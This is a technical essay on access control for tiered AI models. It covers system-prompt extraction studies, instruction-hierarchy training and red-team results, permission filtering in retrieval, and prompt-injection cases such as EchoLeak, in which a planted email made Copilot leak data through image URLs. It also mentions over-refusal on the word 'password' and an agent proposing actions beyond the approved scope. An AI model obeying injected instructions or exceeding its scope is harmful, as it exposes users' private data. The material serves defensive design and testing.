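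Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, drew another conclusion from the Mythos incident, telling SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". This is true of a rule that evaluators should stick to their assigned models, but not of a server that checks the entitlement on every request, since that check works the same way whether or not the evaluator has read the rules.

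### What a secret name is worth

A name that is hard to guess slows people down. Suppose a company builds its model names from one of four product names, one of 20 version numbers and a date from the past year. An outsider who tries one name per second can get through all 29,200 combinations in about eight hours. If a press release then gives the product and the version, only the 365 dates are left, which take about six minutes to try. A leaked list of older names can do even more damage because it reveals the naming pattern.

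The company could use a random name instead. With 128 random bits, an outsider making a million guesses per second would need more than 10²⁴ years on average to find it. But the name would then be a password that every authorised user shares, with the same weaknesses as the secret phrases in password-locked models. The company couldn't withdraw it from one person without changing it for everyone. It would also appear in places where people wouldn't write a password, such as configuration files, error messages, bills and screenshots. A provider that wants to be honest about fallback would also have to print the model's name next to the answer.

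Wrong guesses help the defender spot an intruder. An outsider working through 365 dates will make about 180 mistakes on average before finding the right one, far more than a customer who mistypes a name, so the server can slow or suspend the account. Varadarajan, in Hackread, recommends going further by planting decoys that reveal an intruder. For an AI company, a decoy could be a model name that has no model behind it and that legitimate users have no reason to request. These measures catch people who search, but they may miss a group that has studied the naming format and gets it right the first time.

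Companies also have commercial reasons to keep names quiet, since competitors can learn from a name that a product is coming. That is a reasonable use of secrecy, and a leak does limited harm. Saltzer and Schroeder objected instead to protection mechanisms that depend on attackers not knowing how they work. Under their principle of open design, a mechanism should depend only on specific keys or passwords that the owner can guard and replace.

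OpenAI's handling of the unlisted Daybreak models fits this principle, because access depends on approval, not on knowing the name. If Anthropic had printed Mythos Preview's location in its announcement on 7 April, checking each person's entitlement would still have kept the group out, unless the contractor was approved to use the model.

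## Secrets in system prompts, documents and tools

If everyone may use a model, an entitlement check can't protect a secret that the server puts in the model's context. The model computes each token of its answer from all the text in that context, including the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool output. An instruction such as "never mention the salary file" just adds more text to the context. It makes some answers less likely, but the file still affects the computation, so noninterference usually fails.

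### Tiers made from system prompts

A homework tutor might run on one model with two system prompts, one that gives teachers full solutions and one that gives pupils hints. If the developer pastes the answer key into both prompts and tells the model not to give it to pupils, every pupil's conversation still contains the key. Pupils can't extract the key from their conversations if it is only in the teachers' prompt.

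A teacher can still leak the teachers' prompt. A pupil who pastes a copy into another chatbot gets most of what the teachers' tier offers, because the prompt is the only difference between the tiers.

People can ask a model for its prompt or infer it from ordinary answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PRSA, a method that reconstructs complex prompts from the model's responses to carefully designed queries. A rule against quoting the prompt does little to stop this, because a prompt is meant to change the answers.

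### How much of a prompt comes out

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a software agent to try to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models. The agent had 28 ways of asking and learned which worked on each model. Most models responded to a single request to describe themselves, but eight needed a longer conversation.

The team usually had no true prompt to compare with, so they checked whether repeated attempts produced similar text, and whether different ways of asking did too. All 41 models passed the team's consistency threshold of 0.7, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate.

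That figure overstates how much was extracted. Only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. About 12 gave detailed rules in their own words, and 28 gave little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines. A model without any system prompt could produce such a description from its training just as consistently. A consistent answer can also be false. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one.

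The evidence is better where the true prompt is known. Zheng and colleagues scored how close their version of each prompt was in meaning to the true one, with identical texts scoring 1. Their version of Grok's prompt scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. For two programming assistants with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the scores were 0.87 and 0.67.

They also tested defences by giving four leading models prompts they had written themselves. The average similarity was 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with an instruction not to reveal the prompt, though Claude Opus 4.5 gave away slightly more with that instruction than without it. Describing the known extraction techniques in the prompt lowered the average to 0.587. Prompts for AI assistants resemble each other anyway, so a score of 0.587 doesn't mean that 59% of the text was extracted.

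Scores based on shared words are even harder to interpret. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. On a common measure of word overlap, a false version that tells the agent to refuse to do this scores 84 out of 100, while a correct version in different words scores 27.

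Li and colleagues also found that an older extraction method did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the service showed only the final answer. Their own method rebuilds the prompt section by section and recovered more from the six agents they tested. Longer prompts and hidden intermediate steps therefore make extraction harder but don't prevent it.

Leaks can also help honest users. In August 2025, Willison wrote about instructions that OpenAI apparently added to GPT-5 requests through the API, which had surfaced in the model's answers. He said he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. A provider that publishes its prompt, as xAI did, loses nothing when someone extracts it.

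### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to make models follow a system prompt's rules by training them to rank instructions by source. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). OpenAI currently ranks system messages first, then the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and text returned by tools.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranked sources allow, and C the set that the next source asks for. The model should choose from

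B ∩ C if the two sets overlap, and from B otherwise.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model can still answer in French when the user asks it to. But if the user asks for the PIN, the two instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request.

The OpenAI team trained GPT-5 Mini on simple tasks of this kind, such as keeping a password secret or avoiding a banned word. A program graded each response, and another model wrote new attacks throughout training. Then 127 paid workers, who were offered a bounty for success, attacked the resulting models and refined their attempts as they went.

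| Model under attack | Tasks | Tasks the workers broke | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After the training | 265 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the training, with a second check of each response | 268 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training clearly helped. The second check may have helped too, but a gap like the one between 11.7% and 7.1% would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the tasks were independent. These rates cover 19 types of task, so the rate for secrets alone could be higher or lower.

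If the reported win rate reflects human judgement, people preferred GPT-5 Mini's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 71% of the time before the training and 66% after it. Scores on science and mathematics hardly changed. Guo and colleagues had to include tasks in which a password was not confidential, because a model can otherwise learn to refuse whenever the word "password" appears.

Just stating the ranking in the prompt is much less effective. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites a benchmark, IHEval, on which models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and stating the ranking explicitly helped little. The trained behaviour can also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a user tries to extract a secret from the system prompt, and reports that one of the new models had got worse on its instruction-ranking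 tests.

An 11.7% failure rate against determined people may be acceptable for a rule about tone, but not for a password that opens something else.

### Retrieval in a company assistant

Companies put far more valuable secrets into a model's context when they connect it to their documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first indexes the documents by splitting them into short chunks and turning each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have similar numbers. It also labels each chunk with its document's permissions.

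When an employee asks a question, the system searches for the closest chunks and filters out those the employee isn't allowed to read. It puts the rest into the model's context, and the model writes an answer, often with citations.

The filter can run as part of the search or after it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares both with a third arrangement, a separate index for each group of documents. Filtering by label during the search keeps restricted chunks out of the results, but a change in permissions means updating every affected chunk. Filtering afterwards is the easiest to build and the weakest, because the database has already returned the restricted text and only that one filter keeps it from the model. Separate indexes give the strongest isolation, but they require duplicate documents and a growing number of combinations. The book's own example filters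 by label during the search, filters the results again afterwards, and keeps a separate index for the most restricted class.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri in which the database itself enforced permissions on each row. Leaks between customers fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. If both figures come from 1,000 queries, the drop is from two leaks to none, which could easily be chance. The better reason to trust this design is that the database never returns a row the user may not read, provided the row is labelled correctly and the check has no bugs.

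Some developers use a language model to decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo et al., 2025) reported 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.89 for this approach on invented roles and documents. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. A learned filter has the same weakness as models trained to refuse by role.

### One public document and one payroll document

Suppose a company has two documents about Priya Shah. A notice that all staff can read announces that she joined as head of sales in March. A payroll file that only the payroll team can read gives her salary as £142,000 and records that she will leave in June with a settlement. A clerk asks the assistant for news about her.

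If the filter runs before the search, the system searches only the notice, and the clerk learns that Shah joined in March. The answer would be the same if the payroll file did not exist, which is what noninterference requires. (The response time could still differ if the database does extra work for restricted files.)

If the filter runs after a search that returns only the best match, the search returns the payroll file, the filter removes it, and the assistant reports that it found nothing. Without the payroll file, the search would have returned the notice, so a clerk who has seen the notice can guess that something restricted ranked above it. Real systems retrieve more than one chunk, but the same thing happens whenever restricted chunks fill the list. The system can keep searching until it has enough permitted chunks, but the extra time may then become a side channel.

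In the weakest design, the model receives both documents and an instruction to withhold payroll information. It can give away the restricted file in several ways:

- A summary might read "Shah joined in March and will lead sales until the summer". It contains no payroll figures, so a filter that looks for salaries would pass it, but it reveals that she is leaving.
- A citation might attach the file name "Settlement – P. Shah" to a harmless sentence.
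- A refusal might read "I cannot share details of her settlement", which confirms that there is one. Even a plain "I cannot share that" is revealing if the assistant answers "I found nothing" about colleagues who have no such file.

A model that refuses to state the salary may still answer whether it is above a certain amount. If the clerk knows the salary is between £0 and £256,000, eight truthful yes-or-no answers narrow it to a £1,000 range, because each answer halves the range.

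Real products sometimes reveal information by the way they refuse a request. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which the writer asked Microsoft's Copilot Chat about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity label. The email was in the writer's own organisation, so probably nothing leaked, but the same reply to somebody without access to the email would confirm that the project existed.

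| Where the restriction applies | Does the model receive the payroll file? | How the clerk could still learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | No | Response time, or a wrong label |
| After the search | No, if the filter works | Missing results, response time, or a wrong label |
| In the model's instructions | Yes | Summary, citation, refusal or repeated questions |

Every filter depends on the labels. If a manager copies Shah's salary into the minutes of a meeting and shares them with all staff, the filter will correctly let the clerk read them. *Protection Is Not One Event* cites work in which defences stayed vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Some systems also follow links from one document to another. They need a check at every step, or a search could start at the public notice and follow a link to the payroll file. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*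 (2026) describes a system, Retrieval Pivot, that makes such checks.

The person who asks may not be the only reader. If a payroll manager has the assistant draft an email to the clerk, checking only the manager's access would let the assistant use the payroll file in the draft. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that leaks can happen in routine drafting without any attack, and argues for fixed access checks that cover every user involved. The system would then retrieve only what both the manager and the clerk may read. The draft would be less informed, and the manager would have to add any payroll details deliberately.

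### Old permissions and saved answers

The labels in an index are copies of the original permissions, so they can go out of date. If an employee leaves the payroll team at nine in the morning and the company updates its index at midnight, the filter will still treat that person as payroll staff for 15 hours, even though they can no longer open the original folder. Checking the original permissions just before the chunks reach the model closes this gap, but the extra lookup for each document slows the answer.

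The second check can remove a chunk that the employee has lost the right to read, but it can't restore one that an outdated label kept out of the search. New permissions therefore take effect late, which is inconvenient but doesn't leak anything.

To reduce costs, a system may save its answers and reuse them when somebody asks a similar question. If a payroll manager asks why Shah is leaving and the clerk asks the same an hour later, the clerk could receive the manager's answer without the system running any search or filter. This is worse than the leak through timing in shared prompt caches, because the clerk gets the text itself.

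The system can prevent this by recording which documents each answer used and checking that a new reader has permission to see all of them. Sharing answers only between people with identical permissions is simpler but allows less reuse, and the system still has to discard those answers when permissions or documents change. Operators also have to decide what to do with old conversations. After an employee loses access to a file, the chat history may still contain its contents, and a later question can bring them back into the model's context.

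### The confused deputy

Permission checks limit what an assistant may read, but not whose instructions it follows. An assistant becomes a confused deputy if someone who lacks its permissions can direct how it uses them.

This can happen through an ordinary request if the assistant queries the payroll database with its own account. Similarly, a vendor's platform may have passed on the Mythos evaluators' requests under the vendor's credentials.

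Secrets can also leak when the attacker has no account. In indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page, document or email, and the assistant reads them while working for a legitimate user. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that checking the user's identity before retrieval does not prevent this, because a document that everyone may read can contain the instructions.

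Screening the text is difficult because the same sentence can be information in one setting and an instruction in another. In an example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the assistant reads an email for the user. Depending on the rest of the conversation, the email is either material to process or a request to share the details. A filter that checks only the email can't always tell which.

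### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats.

Itay Ravia, who heads the research group that found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Copilot, explains its cause in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions with a hidden purpose. When the employee later asked Copilot about an everyday subject, its search might retrieve that email along with internal material. The model would then follow the instructions and put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the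 information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Several safeguards failed in turn. Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions missed the email because it seemed to address its human reader. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise every form of link. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one approved site was a Microsoft service that would itself contact an outside address.

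Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and files it had fetched for the employee. Ravia knew of no affected customers and writes that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not need to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

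Ravia compares the email to a program with few permissions that uses a more powerful program to reach protected data, and he proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for such attacks. Willison (2025) replied that the pattern was not new and did not need its own term. An earlier case supports him. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a planted email also made the assistant collect private information, though the victim still had to click a link, which EchoLeak did not require. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

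Later flaws followed the same pattern. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might not have noticed anything unusual on its own network. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw that could have allowed data theft with one click. The exposed data included authentication codes, according to *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026).

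Providers can stop malicious text from making a model leak private data without recognising the text. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 says that once the model has called a connector, such as one for email, it may browse only stored copies of web pages. The model then can't send private data out through a live web request, but it also can't look up anything current.

*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes a preview setting that can keep the planted text out by stopping Copilot from drawing on external or untrusted emails. Microsoft leaves it off by default, perhaps because many employees want help with those emails.

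### Copilot and the confidential emails

In January 2026, Microsoft found a different fault in Copilot Chat. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a policy that keeps Copilot from processing them. In advisory CW1226324, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft said "a code issue" had let Copilot pick up labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected.

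Microsoft told Fox News (*Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*) that Copilot could return content from confidential emails the user had written, but that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The company began rolling out a fix in early February and later said it had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. It did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

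England's National Health Service posted a notice about the fault. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report in which the service said that the emails had remained visible only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed.

If Microsoft's account is right, the fault broke a rule about what the assistant may process, but did not let one employee read another's email. The rule still matters because a summary may lose the original email's label, and an employee could then paste it into a report for people who aren't allowed to read that email.

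Unlike EchoLeak, in which an attacker defeated several safeguards, this fault needed no attacker. The policy was in place, but Microsoft's code did not apply it to two folders. A company that tested the policy only on its inboxes would have concluded that it worked.

### The user's permissions or one powerful account

A company can connect an assistant to its tools in two basic ways. It can pass on the user's own permissions, usually as a temporary credential, so that when a clerk uses the assistant, the payroll database rejects the same requests it would reject from the clerk directly. Or it can give the assistant one account with broad access and rely on the assistant's software to limit what each user can see.

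Passing on each user's permissions lets every tool keep enforcing its own access rules, and the tool's records show which person was behind each request. But every tool has to support this. The assistant must also manage credentials for thousands of people and renew them during long tasks, and a report that runs overnight may fail because the employee's credential has expired. Reusing results between users also becomes harder.

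A single account for the assistant is easier to set up and works for tasks that don't belong to a specific user. But the company has to rebuild every tool's permission rules inside the assistant and keep them up to date, and one missing check can expose everything the account can reach. The tool records only that a request came from the assistant, so investigators need the assistant's records to find out which user it was for.

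As with a leaked key, the damage from an attack depends on what the assistant's credential gives access to. Say a typical employee can open 2,000 of a company's 100,000 documents. An attacker who takes control of the assistant can read at most those 2,000 if it uses that employee's permissions, but potentially all 100,000 if it uses one powerful account.

Even 2% can include a lot of damaging material. EchoLeak worked on an assistant that drew on what the employee could already access, so limiting an assistant to its user's permissions reduces the harm planted instructions can do but doesn't stop them from working. An AI assistant with a chief executive's access would still be an attractive target.

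Many companies will need both arrangements. The software that builds the index needs an account that can read every document, but it doesn't have to answer questions or follow instructions from users. The assistant that talks to employees can search the index with each employee's permissions. Overnight reports can run under an account with access to only the files they need.

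## Designs that keep privileged behaviour out of reach

An assistant can use an employee's own permissions only if the server has identified that employee. A provider with several access tiers must likewise identify its customers. A sound design therefore first identifies the user, then checks what that user may do, and loads privileged material only if the check succeeds.

### Taking the role from a credential

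The server verifies a credential, finds the account it belongs to and reads the role from its own records. It ignores anything in the prompt about who the user is, so nobody gains a permission by typing "I am an administrator". This requires someone to enrol every user and remove those who leave. Anyone who steals a working credential still gets its role.

Removing someone's access is easier if each credential belongs to a particular person. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes an older kind of API key that belongs to a workspace and keeps working after the employee who created it has left. Anthropic now recommends keys tied to a person or to a service account, which is a named identity for software. A personal key stops working when its owner leaves the organisation. Any shared software using that key also stops working, so Anthropic recommends service accounts for shared software.

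Anthropic is phasing out long-lived keys for security work. Red Team Access and Specialized Access already require customers to turn API keys off, according to Anthropic. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but from 15 December 2026 it will not accept any API keys.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to use a physical security key, which holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device. But OpenAI warns that a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently, and its support staff cannot override this.

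Strong credentials don't correct mistakes in enrolment. For example, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts the fault had affected. Better login security would not have helped, because the fault was in how OpenAI decided who should have access.

### Workload identity federation

A person has to touch a security key to use it, so software that runs unattended can't use one. Developers have usually given such software an API key instead, which can end up in a configuration file or a public code repository. Workload identity federation replaces the API key with an identity the software already has from the system it runs on, such as a company's cloud account.

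Suppose a company runs a nightly security scan. In the set-up that Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes, an administrator tells Anthropic which identity provider to trust, creates a service account for the scan, and writes a rule that connects the two. The rule might accept only tokens that the company's cloud has issued to that program.

When the scan starts, the cloud gives it a signed token that identifies it. The scan sends this token to Anthropic and names the rule that should apply. Anthropic verifies the signature, compares the token's contents with the rule, and returns a temporary access token for the service account. The scan then uses the access token for its requests.

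If L is the lifetime set in the rule and r is the time left on the cloud's token, both in seconds, the access token lasts

max(60, min(L, 2r)).

L is 3,600 by default. If the cloud's token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes. A thief who copies it can use it for at most that long, compared with up to a week for a seven-day API key. By default, Anthropic also rejects a second attempt to exchange the same identity token if the token carries a unique identifier.

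Federation doesn't help if the thief controls the machine, because the machine can keep requesting new tokens. An administrator may also write too broad a rule and admit more software than intended, since rules can match every program whose name begins in a certain way. Anthropic also warns that a permanent secret one step earlier, such as a cloud password that can create identity tokens, can undermine federation.

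During the switch from API keys to federation, a company may believe it has stopped using keys when it hasn't. Anthropic's software checks for an API key before it checks for federation settings, so it uses any key the company forgot to remove. The company has to remove the old key from the program's settings and then delete the key itself.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* specifies that exchanging a token never creates a new identity, project or workspace membership. Administrators have to set those up beforehand, so a program with a valid identity but no permissions gets no access.

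### Restricting the network

An access token works for whoever holds it, so a provider can also check where a request comes from. OpenAI requires this by default for GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a customer lists up to 50 network addresses or ranges, and OpenAI rejects API requests from anywhere else, even with a valid key.

This stops a thief from using a copied key on another network, but not from sending requests from a compromised machine inside the approved network. It also doesn't restrict sign-in to OpenAI's website. The customer has to find the address of every system that calls the API, including backup systems, or an emergency switch to the backup will fail.

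A project's list replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it, so an organisation that permits only its head office can have a project that permits a much wider range. Administrators need to check the list that applies to each project.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes a check that requires each request to come with an accepted certificate as well as the usual API key. The customer's machine must prove that it holds the certificate's private key, so someone who copies only the API key cannot use it. The customer then has to guard and replace the private key as well as the API key.

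### Checking permission on every route

Once the server has identified the account, it looks for a record that allows the account to use the requested feature through this interface. If it finds none, it rejects the request. OpenAI applies this rule to models, stating that "the model ID alone doesn't grant access".

The server has to check permission for the model it finally selects, even if it reached that model through an alias or a fallback, and repeat the check when a user reopens a stored conversation. A single checking service shared by all interfaces is safest, since separate copies of the rules tend to become inconsistent. Every privileged request then has to wait for that service. The check also can't detect permissions that an administrator was wrong to grant.

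OpenAI and Anthropic both require an administrator to turn on access after approval, except on Anthropic's smaller plans, where it turns on automatically. Neither allows access in the API project or workspace that an organisation's traffic uses by default. OpenAI lets only an owner of the whole API organisation enable Daybreak in another project. Anthropic's customers assign each tier to another workspace or, on the Enterprise plan, to a role. Anthropic makes every service account a member of the default workspace, so a tier assigned there would reach every program the customer had registered.

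Anthropic's limits on users also take effect automatically. In the two higher tiers, every organisation administrator counts towards the limit, even one who never uses the model. If a company with Red Team Access has 60 testers and 15 other administrators, it has reached the limit of 75. Adding one more person removes the tier from every workspace until the company is back within the limit. This prevents the programme from growing unnoticed, but carelessly adding one person can interrupt the whole team's work. The limit also doesn't restrict how much each user can do.

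### Loading privileged material after the check

The server should load restricted weights, documents and tools only after it has confirmed that the user has permission to use them. For example, it can filter documents before a search or load a different adapter for each user. This makes the service slower or more expensive, because the server can't prepare one set of material for everybody. If a restricted document is mislabelled, users without permission can still receive it.

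When a model can use tools, its actions need another check while it is working. An approved tester may ask for a scan of one machine, and the model may then propose scanning a neighbouring one. OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with the approved scope before running it, deny unauthorised actions, and hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for a person to approve. It also advises them to enforce limits on files and network access independently of the model. Human approval slows long tasks, and a tired reviewer may approve something harmful.

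Caches and logs need the same permissions as the material they contain. The server can keep a separate cache for each account, or store the required permissions with each saved item and check them before reuse. If 100 customers begin their requests with the same long instructions, a server with separate caches may have to process those instructions 100 times instead of once. Separate caches prevent customers from getting each other's saved answers, but requests that share a queue can still affect each other's waiting times.

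Logs are easy to overlook because customers don't see them. A log of a red team's conversations contains the exploits the model wrote, so a support worker who can read it gets many of the benefits of Red Team Access without applying for it. The provider should restrict access to the text of conversations more tightly than access to routine records such as request times, though this will make some faults harder for support staff to diagnose.

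### Uniform refusals and failing closed

Uniform refusals hide whether a restricted resource exists. For example, Anthropic's API returns the same 404 error whether the workspace named in a request doesn't exist or the sender can't use it.

The drawback is that an honest customer can't tell a typing mistake from a missing permission. The server can log the real reason internally and attach a request number to the error so support staff can look it up. Both refusals also have to take the same time.

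OpenAI's network restriction returns a distinctive error, `ip_not_authorized`. If the server sends it only when the key is valid, a thief learns that the stolen key works and only has to be used from an approved network. This small leak is probably acceptable for most customers, because the error clearly explains why their backup system has stopped working. Uniform refusals are most useful for hiding things whose existence is secret, so they don't help with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has announced publicly.

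The server also needs a rule for when its own checks fail. A design that fails closed refuses privileged requests when the entitlement service is unavailable, so an attacker can't gain access by overloading the service. But authorised users lose privileged access during outages. A service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, possibly while a customer is responding to an attack.

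During an outage, the server can still offer the public tier, which needs no special permission, as long as it tells users about the change. It could also accept recently confirmed permissions for a few minutes. That would prevent many short interruptions, but someone who had just lost access would keep it a little longer.

### When another company handles the request

These measures are harder to apply when a customer buys access through a company other than the model's developer. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through Amazon Bedrock. AWS identifies the customer, but the model's developer often sets the eligibility rules, so the two companies have to agree on which AWS account has which entitlement.

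Customers still need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak through Bedrock, where the Blue model has its own name, `openai.gpt-daybreak-blue-5.6-sol`. In OpenAI's own API, customers choose the tier with a separate setting. Using the Bedrock name must not be enough to get access, so AWS has to check the account. A developer who moves a program from one service to the other can't assume that the same settings control the safeguards.

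Credential rules may also differ. AWS's getting-started guide for GPT-5.6 Cyber has new users generate a long-term API key. Anthropic prohibits such keys for its higher tiers on its own API. A large company may replace the key with something safer, but the developer's rules protect Bedrock customers only if AWS also applies them.

Monitoring has been another difficulty. When Fable 5 came out in June, Bedrock customers had to agree to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, including for human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). An early edition of AWS's *Data retention* said Bedrock blocked the model for anyone who hadn't chosen the data-sharing setting. Access was therefore denied by default, but customers had to give up some privacy to get it.

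AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and says that content no longer leaves AWS under it. AWS staff now review content for models whose developers require human review. Anthropic, however, says Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, so it limits its Cyber Verification Program on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption from data retention. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the companies may mean different kinds of review, or one may not have updated its documentation.

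On another service, Claude Platform on AWS, customers can sign in with their existing AWS identities and permissions, but Anthropic handles retained data under the same controls as on its own API. The service offers all three cyber tiers, so a cloud login need not prevent the developer from monitoring use.

A reseller can hide the user from the model's developer even if the reseller's own security is good. OpenRouter's *Workload identity federation* lets a customer's program exchange its identity for a temporary OpenRouter token, which identifies the program to OpenRouter. But if OpenRouter then forwards the request with its own key, the developer sees only OpenRouter.

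The developer can check each customer's entitlement itself if it requires the reseller to pass on a signed statement of the customer's identity. Otherwise, the developer should give the reseller only the features that all of the reseller's customers may use. As a step towards identifying customers, Anthropic has those who apply through a third-party platform link their account there to an Anthropic account.

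A label for each user also helps limit the consequences of abuse. OpenAI lets developers send a `safety_identifier` for each end user. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it can suspend that user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. But the developer supplies the label, so it doesn't prove who the user is.

### A permission test plan

Suppose a provider has four tiers and five privileged features. The table shows which tiers should have access to each feature. Employees don't get everything, because they don't necessarily need a tool for testing exploits.

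| Feature | Public | Defender | Red team | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced cyber safeguards | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Specialised cyber model | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Exploit-testing tool | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Files on unpatched flaws | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| Unreleased adapter | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

If the provider offers a chat app, an API and access through a cloud platform, it has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 combinations to test. It should try to reach the feature in four ways for each combination:

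- A direct request names the feature.
- An alias test uses another name for it, such as a "latest" model name or a shared link.
- A fallback test forces the system to hand over the request, for example by triggering a classifier.
- A cache test has an authorised user make a request first, and then repeats it from the account under test.

This makes 240 tests. If the permissions are the same on all three interfaces, the request should succeed in 96 tests and be refused in 144. The 96 matter too, because a system that refused every request would still pass the other 144.

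A model may decline a request even though the server wrongly gave it the restricted file, so testers shouldn't rely on the model's answer alone. The provider can put a random phrase in a test file and search the server's records for it to see whether the file reached the model. An ordinary permission check gives the same result each time, so one test per case is informative, whereas a model trained to refuse would need many.

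The provider can repeat the 96 permitted tests just after withdrawing access, and all 240 with the entitlement service switched off. All 336 additional tests should end in refusal, after allowing for any published delay. The provider should run the whole set again whenever it adds a model, an interface or a fallback route, though the tests will still cover only the routes that somebody thought to include.

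### Testing for noninterference

A system can refuse every request it should and still leak privileged information to an outsider. To test for this, the provider can build two copies of the system that differ only in their privileged contents. One copy might hold a file about a merger, and the other a file of the same size about a factory closure. The tester sends both copies the same requests from a public account and compares everything that comes back, including errors, token counts, model names and response times.

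The provider can fix the random choices the model makes, which an outside auditor normally can't do. Both copies should then produce identical text, provided that the hardware also performs the calculations in the same order, and any difference would need an explanation. Response times vary even on a lightly loaded machine, so the provider has to measure them repeatedly and compare their distributions.

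Another test keeps the file contents fixed and compares a run in which privileged users search files and use the specialised model with one in which they do nothing. This closely follows Goguen and Meseguer's definition and can reveal leaks through shared queues that a comparison of file contents would miss.

Passing these tests is strong evidence that the requests the provider tried don't trigger privileged behaviour. To rule out leaks from untested requests, the provider has to argue from the system's design, for example that the public server has no connection to the privileged files. It can confirm this by inspecting the code and network settings.

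### Separate deployments or one shared model

The most direct way to remove such connections is to run privileged models on separate servers, with their own storage, caches and queues. Then a missing check on the public API can't expose a privileged model, because the public servers can't reach it. Customers also can't measurably slow down each other's requests.

Separate servers cost more than shared ones. If red teams need four servers at their busiest but only one on average, the provider has to pay for four, and an average of three sit idle. In a shared system, the public could use that spare capacity. With separate servers, the provider also has to update two deployments, and a security fix may reach one later than the other.

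Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, Anthropic could run them on separate servers without training another model. That would remove shared caches, but the public deployment would still depend on its classifiers.

A developer can keep some behaviour out of its public model by training a separate model for it. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all the requests about advanced attacks even with Blue access, so a failure in the Blue permission check would have exposed little of the behaviour OpenAI reserved for its Cyber models. But Sol may still have had the knowledge, and someone who got past its refusals might have received useful help.

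Separate servers are worth the expense for a small and dangerous tier. A shared model with strict checks is reasonable for lower tiers, where many customers need access and the extra behaviour is less harmful. OpenAI has moved towards sharing at the account level, where some customers can now use a project with its own Daybreak controls instead of a separate API organisation. This makes administration easier, but one wrong project setting can matter more than before.

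### Monitoring and customers' privacy

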